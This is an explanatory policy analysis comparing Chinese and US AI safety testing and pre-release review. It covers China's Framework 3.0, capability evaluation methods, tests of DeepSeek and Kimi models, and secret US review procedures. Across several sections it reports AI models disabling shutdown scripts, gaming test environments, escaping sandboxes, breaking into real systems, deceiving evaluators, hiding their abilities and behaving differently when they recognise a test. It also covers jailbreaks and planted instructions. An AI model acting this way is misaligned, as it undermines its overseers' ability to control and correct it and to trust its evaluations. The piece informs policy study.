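| Application | Use, misuse and abuse of AI | An agent exceeding its permissions, a robot injuring someone, automated cyberattacks |
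| Secondary | AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, possible escape from human control |

The framework's catalog of risks includes both dangers to the public and problems for Chinese industry. For example, it lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent risk, in the same chapter as poisoned data. An American safety law would not count a chip shortage as a hazard of AI. The framework uses the term "catastrophic risks" only to call for research into shared principles for dealing with them.

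Agents and robots now have their own headings. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the change by noting that earlier internet rules dealt mostly with real-world conduct that had moved online, whereas what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

The passage closest to American worries about frontier models appears under inherent risks and is headed "behavior deviating from expectations." TC260 warns that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the text gives cases from industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept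 working. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 does not name a company, but the description fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

TC260 draws an awkward conclusion for regulators, which is that such behavior calls into question whether safety evaluations work at all.

The framework's section on cyberattacks covers attacks by both people using AI and AI agents acting on their own. Attackers can now instruct AI in ordinary language, and defenses built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. An agent given a legitimate task may also decide by itself to carry out an attack. SB 53's hacking clause covers only this last case.

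### How the loss-of-control passage changed

The first framework, from September 2024, listed loss of control as the most remote of AI's social effects, after lost jobs and the electricity consumption of data centers. Geopolitechs describes the scenario as AI "developing self-awareness beyond human control."

The 2025 version of the framework added a principle on preventing loss of control and practical measures such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and said people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among its most important changes.

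In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely to occur soon, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI.

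By September 2026 the emphasis had shifted from what future systems might become to what current agents do. Framework 3.0 still lists escape from human control among the secondary risks, but its principle on the subject now begins with agents whose behavior gets out of control. That principle repeats almost word for word the safeguards Xi called for in July. The chapter on inherent risks lists the deception and unauthorized access described above as faults that models already have.

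In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms recursively learn, optimize and improve themselves. It writes that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance." The preface does not specify how much self-improvement would be too much or who should measure it.

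Two weeks earlier, on 1 September, CAC cybersecurity official Wang Lihong had told reporters that the risk of extreme loss of control was emerging. Wang cited frontier models that had escaped sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real systems, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

It is still hard to tell how much of this concerns superintelligence rather than unreliable software. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese word covers both a machine that fails to follow its rules, such as a jammed factory robot, and one that people can no longer manage. I read the 2026 text as mainly about agents that exceed their permissions, and to a lesser extent about superintelligence.

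### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, testers start with tasks whose outcome software can check. A common design is a practice network with a secret string of characters on its best-protected machine, and the model succeeds only if it returns the string. The tasks should range from easy to very hard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks from novice to expert, with expert tasks typically requiring at least ten years of experience.

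A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that runs its commands and returns the results. They decide which programs it may use, how long it may work and how many times it may try. The tests run in a sandbox, a set of machines sealed off from real networks.

The software then records success or failure, and the score is usually the share of attempts that succeed. Small tests give imprecise scores. If a model solves 30 percent of 40 independent tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way:

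*1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.14*

A five-point difference between two models on such a test means very little.

A score is also hard to interpret until officials know how people do on the same tasks, so testers recruit people with known experience or record how long a skilled person takes. UK AISI used such comparisons and found that models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. The models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent. In biology, testers cannot ask a model to make a pathogen, so they use safer substitutes such as diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure. UK AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at diagnosing these failures.

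A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers did not get the best out of it. The model may have refused, lacked a useful tool or run out of time. This is why the company safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

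*1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88*

An official who sees a 10 percent score might feel reassured, while an attacker who can afford 20 attempts would probably get in.

The model may also hold back during a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. When a model recognizes a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, even if it isn't cheating.

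High scores can overstate what a model could do in a real attack, because a practice network may have no security staff watching for intruders. Even so, a success proves that the model can do the task under some conditions, while a model that fails may still be capable of it.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American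 models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task.

Those figures are out of date, since every model in the comparison is more than a year old. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack from it. ExploitBench therefore doesn't test the ability to find new flaws, the skill that made Mythos Preview famous. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. That gap is too wide to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size.

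An American company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

On 8 December UK AISI announced that the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had closed this gap by matching Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Chinese model did not refuse any of the tasks and that the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The July and December tests differed, so comparing them does not give a rate of improvement. The December result matters more for policy than the July one because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

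American legislators also worry that Chinese models may differ in ways that standard tests miss. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included this among its findings in a November report on Chinese models. This is possible with both Chinese and American models, because testers can find a hidden behavior only if they happen to create the conditions that trigger it.

### Chinese objections to the comparisons

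Wang Lihong's list of AI risks on 1 September also included "technological hegemony." Jiemian reported that Wang accused certain countries of using their influence over public opinion to fabricate test reports and smear other countries' technology. Wang did not name CAISI or identify a specific error.

The complaint about motive has some support. When the DeepSeek evaluation appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and its officials report informally to the White House, which makes it look less independent.

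The methods are also open to criticism. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison were unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Jailbreak comparisons also favor closed models, whose developers can screen requests on their own servers, over open-weight models that testers run without such filters. The results matter to customers, who may also run an open-weight model without filters, but they are a weaker measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

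None of this shows that the numbers are false. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights, so Chinese laboratories could run the public benchmarks themselves and report any discrepancy. The December finding also fits poorly with the idea that Western testers set out to belittle Chinese technology, since a Chinese model matched one of the most tightly controlled American ones.

### Testing inside China

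Chinese institutions have also published unflattering results. In November 2025, CAICT released tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. Against advanced jailbreaks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT's tests mostly measured whether models would help with an attack, whereas ExploitBench measures whether they can complete one.

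Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and two partner institutions built a harder test called PACEbench. It uses networks of several machines, includes real defenses, and requires the model to work out which machines are vulnerable. Seven frontier models solved some simple tasks involving a single flaw, did much worse on the larger networks, and never got past defenses such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. UK AISI's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that such conclusions can quickly go out of date.

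The laboratory has also worked with Concordia AI on a broader scheme that covers cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. Each risk has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line that no model should cross. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if it crosses a red line, its development or deployment should stop. When the laboratory applied the scheme in 2025, it found no model over a red line. The scheme is the closest Chinese counterpart to the capability thresholds that SB 53 requires large developers to define, but it has no legal force.

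Concordia AI runs a separate platform for monitoring models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports early results, which gave each model a risk index in four domains. Over one year, the highest index on record rose by 31 percent for cyber offense, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices although they were among the most capable, so safeguards evidently lower a model's index. The cyber offense indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell.

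In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, so the August figures may not be comparable with the earlier percentages.

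In July 2026 a research center under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts for a safety benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and will check for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks. None of the six dimensions is a dangerous capability such as hacking or weapons knowledge. China's existing standard for generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five categories, most of them about content, so the new benchmark may automate checks that companies already have to make.

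Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical center that helped draft Framework 3.0, says in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. To meet this need, the framework calls for companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks.

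### Speech and danger

CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. China's binding AI rules, which originated in content control, fit that description.

Chinese institutions study dangerous AI behavior, and a US government office has assessed political speech. CAICT has measured attack code, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for deception and self-replication. In the United States, CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models.

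The claim is much closer to the truth about what the law requires.

| Assessment | Main subject | Who carries it out | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | The developer | Yes, for large frontier developers, which choose their own tests |
| June 2026 order | Hacking | Federal agencies | No; developers volunteer |
| CAISI evaluations | Hacking, other security risks and, for DeepSeek, political narratives | CAISI, sometimes with UK AISI | No |
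| China's content test | Illegal and politically sensitive output | The provider, subject to official checks | Yes, for services that must file |
| Framework 3.0 | Nearly every kind of AI risk | Companies, third parties and regulators | No |
| Industry ministry benchmark | Content, values, reliability and privacy | Under development | No duty to use it so far |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risks | Researchers | No |

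The claim about the United States still needs qualifying, because the binding duty comes from state law and lets developers judge their own results. Chinese guidance can carry more weight than its legal status suggests, since Wen expects regulators to judge companies against Framework 3.0 when supervising them. But a provider could pass the content test that Chinese law requires without anyone testing how well its model can hack.

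## Testing before release in the United States

American officials test how well new models can hack, sometimes before anyone outside the company has used them, but no federal law requires developers to submit a model or wait for the result. CAISI has tested models under agreements with individual companies since 2024. The June 2026 order added a second process, in which the NSA decides which models are covered. The order is public, but the procedure that agencies wrote to carry it out is not. Most of what outsiders know about that procedure comes from people the White House briefed in August.

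### CAISI's agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements, which gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier developers had not signed one.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. Meta was a notable exception. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that by 24 June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models too.

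Some opponents of regulation thought these agreements were enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that developers could give CAISI access to any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials would then have time to identify threats and coordinate a response, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

The June order instead put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

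### The procedure in the June 2026 order

Section 3 gave the three lead agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. They also had to consult the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The White House text lists what a developer should be able to do under the framework:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model," which depends on the secret hacking benchmark.
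2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners."
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the second step, the order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often count them from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. Government access could then begin on 30 January, about two months before the public release. The order does not specify which date applies if the developer has no stage for trusted partners.

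Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, which is longer than some developers now take between releases.

To protect developers who hand over an unreleased model, the order sets conditions on government access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would still be an attractive target for hackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests.

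The order does not assign the technical work of testing to a particular laboratory or provide new money for it. The Congressional Research Service lists the resources and the division of labor among the matters the order leaves unclear.

Once officials have a result, they can designate the model, share the assessment and help choose the trusted partners. Section 3 gives them no power to delay, forbid or attach conditions to a release, and Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

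However, that clause covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's control over exports. Whether Commerce could use what federal testers learned about a model to justify an export restriction would depend on the conditions about "use" in the unpublished framework.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

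The White House briefed industry the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, adds Google. Companies had already seen a draft and sent back edits, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version. A month later, even the companies involved were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

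Several people described the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. One person told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean." This seems to conflict with the order, which has the NSA set a threshold on a hacking benchmark. The two would be consistent if the written definition only helps a company decide whether to come forward and the benchmark then determines whether its model is covered, but this is a guess. In September, companies were still asking how to define a covered model and whom to approach.

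During the review period, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Officials from several offices would take part. Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Further training can change what a model can do, so testing late makes the results more likely to apply to the version customers get. But it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find, and it doesn't address dangers that arise earlier inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

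The framework excludes open models, and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. Testing before release matters most for these models, because their release is irreversible. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An extension would cover American developers such as Nvidia, but probably not Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

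| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No official list |
| When the government gets access | Before and after public release, under the first two agreements | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main subject | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, other security risks | Hacking |
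| Who reviews the model | CAISI | Several offices; the NSA's director designates |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The government has not announced which companies have joined. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that no agreements were made public after the August meeting. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to submit anything, so the list of attendees does not reliably show which companies have joined. The CAISI agreements do not show this either, because a company can have one without using the newer process.

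The White House has not released the framework either. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported, and a lawsuit has since led to very little disclosure. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks expedited disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

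The government responded quickly with 132 pages, which revealed its AI evaluation framework "very partly," according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public text had appeared by early December.

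### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest known case of a company changing a release because the government asked. On 26 June, more than a month before the agencies' deadline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that they had requested the limited preview. It had also told the government who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the statement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

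Accounts differ slightly on the government's role in choosing the partners. OpenAI's statement says only that it told officials who was participating, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. Both versions resemble the third step of the order's framework, in which developers and officials are meant to select partners together, although the framework did not yet exist at the time.

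On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the model went on general release the next day. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

The official position throughout was that OpenAI needed no permission. Section 3(c) was already in force, and nothing in the order required the company to agree to a preview or wait for officials to end it. "Green light" was a reporter's phrase, not the name of a legal decision. Yet OpenAI had wanted to sell the model to everyone on 26 June and delayed at the government's request. It launched the model broadly a day after officials were reported to have approved.

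According to Forlini, Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before release.

### What "voluntary" means when a government asks

A developer that ignores the framework commits no offense under it and pays no fine. The administration could not easily have made the framework compulsory. Just Security, a legal website, argues that a compulsory permit system would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would have quickly blocked any attempt to impose one without that authority.

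A company also has to consider what else the government can do to it. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this an implicit threat to every later frontier model and concludes that the program is "voluntary" in name only. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces."

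The sequence makes the think tank's explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. The government is also an important customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and a company that wants those contracts has a reason to agree even if nobody threatens it. It may also want to avoid releasing a model that attackers use within a week. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative.

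A better test would be what happens to a company that refuses a request under the framework, but no developer is publicly known to have done so. Anthropic's case in June is an imperfect substitute because Commerce acted after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, which is a concern about the product rather than about a refusal. The Center for American Progress describes the action as punishment for not complying with the administration's requests, but accepts that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

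I think "de facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it is too strong for the federal system as a whole. One limited launch doesn't establish that officials can hold back any model they like, or for how long. A licensing authority would also have to apply some standard and give a decision. OpenAI received a request, and the public does not know what the company had to show to satisfy officials.

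The informality also leaves companies with less legal recourse. A developer could normally challenge a license refusal in court, but a request leaves very little to challenge, and under Section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Center for American Progress, which rarely agrees with Thierer about regulation, also objects to the informality.

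### Criticisms and the administration's reasons

The administration argues for a voluntary design in the order's first section. It credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation," and promises to work with industry to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. Speed matters for defense as well as profit, since a hospital cannot use a model to find flaws in its own software while the model awaits approval. Competition with China also mattered, and was reportedly one reason for calling off the May signing. The lobbying firm BGR accepted that some would dislike the 30-day window but called the voluntary framework a "workable starting point" in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

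None of these reasons for not requiring a license explains why the procedure has to be secret. The case for hiding the benchmark's tasks does not apply to a contact address, a timetable or the rules for logging access. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling."

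Secrecy also favors the companies that have seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Less advanced developers may not need the framework yet, and open models are exempt for now. But a startup building its first frontier model would have to plan its launch without seeing rules that its largest competitors have read.

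*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outsider can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that officials turn down cannot tell whether they treated it fairly.

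Its remedy is to bring in research centers that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would assess the models, and federal agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. This would be an improvement, though the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

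The choice of trusted partners would be the easiest part of the system to abuse. The James Madison Institute had warned that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress now sees the same danger in the voluntary system, and imagines a president who gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic one. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because neither the criteria nor the list of partners is public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect testers such as UK AISI.

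Other critics think the tests cover too few risks. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model's values match people's, to protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. According to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the framework described in the leaks does not address many core AI safety concerns. CAISI's wider remit partly fills this gap, and the leaked definition's reference to "national security risks" might also allow a wider review than the hacking benchmark. But neither clearly covers a model that deceives its testers or acts outside its instructions, unless it does so while they are measuring something else.

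The last complaint is that testers who find something alarming cannot act on it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The administration can answer that only Congress could grant a general power to block releases, and that developers have so far been willing to cooperate. That answer is reasonable for a company that wants federal contracts and a good reputation in Washington, but weaker for a developer that wants neither, or for one that disagrees with the testers and has a competitor about to launch. Officials could ask such a developer to wait, but if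 it declined, they would need some means outside the June order to stop it.

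## Security assessment and filing before release in China

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to give officials test accounts, and in practice it cannot launch until they are satisfied. The officials look mainly at what the chatbot says, rather than what it can do. In the United States, by comparison, federal officials can ask to examine a model before its release.

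Article 17 of the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), requires providers whose services could sway or mobilize the public to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. For the filing, Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a company ten working days after launch to submit its details. On paper, the filing looks more like a notice to the regulator than a permit.

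The process is stricter in practice than in the written rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and describes two parallel systems. The old algorithm filing still exists but is largely a formality. The authorities have added a second filing for generative AI models, in which officials test the model themselves, often several times. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal lawmaking might follow.

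### One chatbot's route to release

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch it as a chatbot. It would normally complete the algorithm filing first. For the harder filing, the Guangzhou industry bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists six steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the points that officials will assess.
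3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot passes, the office sends the case to the CAC in Beijing. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. A successful company receives a filing number, and an unsuccessful one has to file again.

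The documents include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the test questions. The company must also describe its algorithm and training data.

Companies give officials two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters on and one with them off. Most chatbots use separate software to screen questions and answers, so the unfiltered account lets officials see what the model itself writes. American developers do something similar when they give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But switching off the filters does not undo refusals that the company has trained into the model, so officials using an unfiltered account may still underestimate what the model can do.

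Officials do not publish what they ask in these live tests. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of the tests to agencies the lawyers did not name, and everyone interviewed expected content to be the main concern. A company may have to retune its model several times, but it cannot formally fail because it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate or see which companies are stuck.

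The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that a filing takes three to six months, but this is only a rough guide. Baidu released Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the measures took effect, but it had been running an invitation-only version since March 2023.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang's account, in which many companies merely have to register their assessments with local offices, with Matt Sheehan's, in which regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. For a public chatbot, Sheehan's description fits the Guangzhou procedure better, because the company needs permission in practice: it receives a number only after two levels of government have tested its product.

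A company that completes a filing does not have to launch the service. In July 2026, seven phone makers, including Apple, Huawei and Samsung, completed filings for AI services that run on the phone itself. *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an industry insider who cautioned that the features might not be open to users yet.

### Filing a model and registering an application

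A company that only builds on someone else's filed model can take an easier route and register its application with the local cyberspace office instead of filing a model. For example, a travel agency could do this if it added an assistant to its app that sends customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen. The Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report for registration. Successful applicants receive a "launch number," which Tech Jack Solutions estimates takes two to three months. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* says foreign companies can also use this route if they build on a model that has already completed its filing.

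The travel agency could lose this shortcut if it changes the model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the agency may still be able to register if it only writes better instructions for a filed model, but it is much more likely to need a full filing if it alters the model's weights, merges it with another model or materially changes its safety layer. AppInChina sells help with these procedures, but the distinction makes sense because retraining can undo the behavior that officials approved.

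By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings therefore averaged about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025, and the number of registered applications more than doubled. Provincial offices publish their own lists. Beijing had 319 filed services by 24 September, according to Beijing Daily's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

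Every live application must display the name and the filing or launch number of the model it uses, which users and app stores can check against the lists. App stores were enforcing similar requirements before the 2023 measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the necessary permits.

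Some companies still connect to a model and go live without registering. Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, that the question of whether this is allowed is often underestimated. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign whose targets include missing filings and registrations, according to Economic Daily's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026).

### After a model changes

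Article 17 also requires providers to report changes to a filing. In November Apple completed filing for the use of its service on tablets and laptops as well as phones, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). Officials can see a change like this, in where a service runs, more easily than a change inside the model. The national standard on generative AI services requires the company to repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update, but does not define "important".

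The CAC's November notice lists 133 new filings for September and October and only one changed filing. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, and their providers almost certainly updated more than one model in two months. Most updates must therefore go through as new filings, as internal reassessments or without any formal step. This matters more for dangerous capabilities than for content, because further training could make a chatbot much better at writing attack code without changing its answers about politics.

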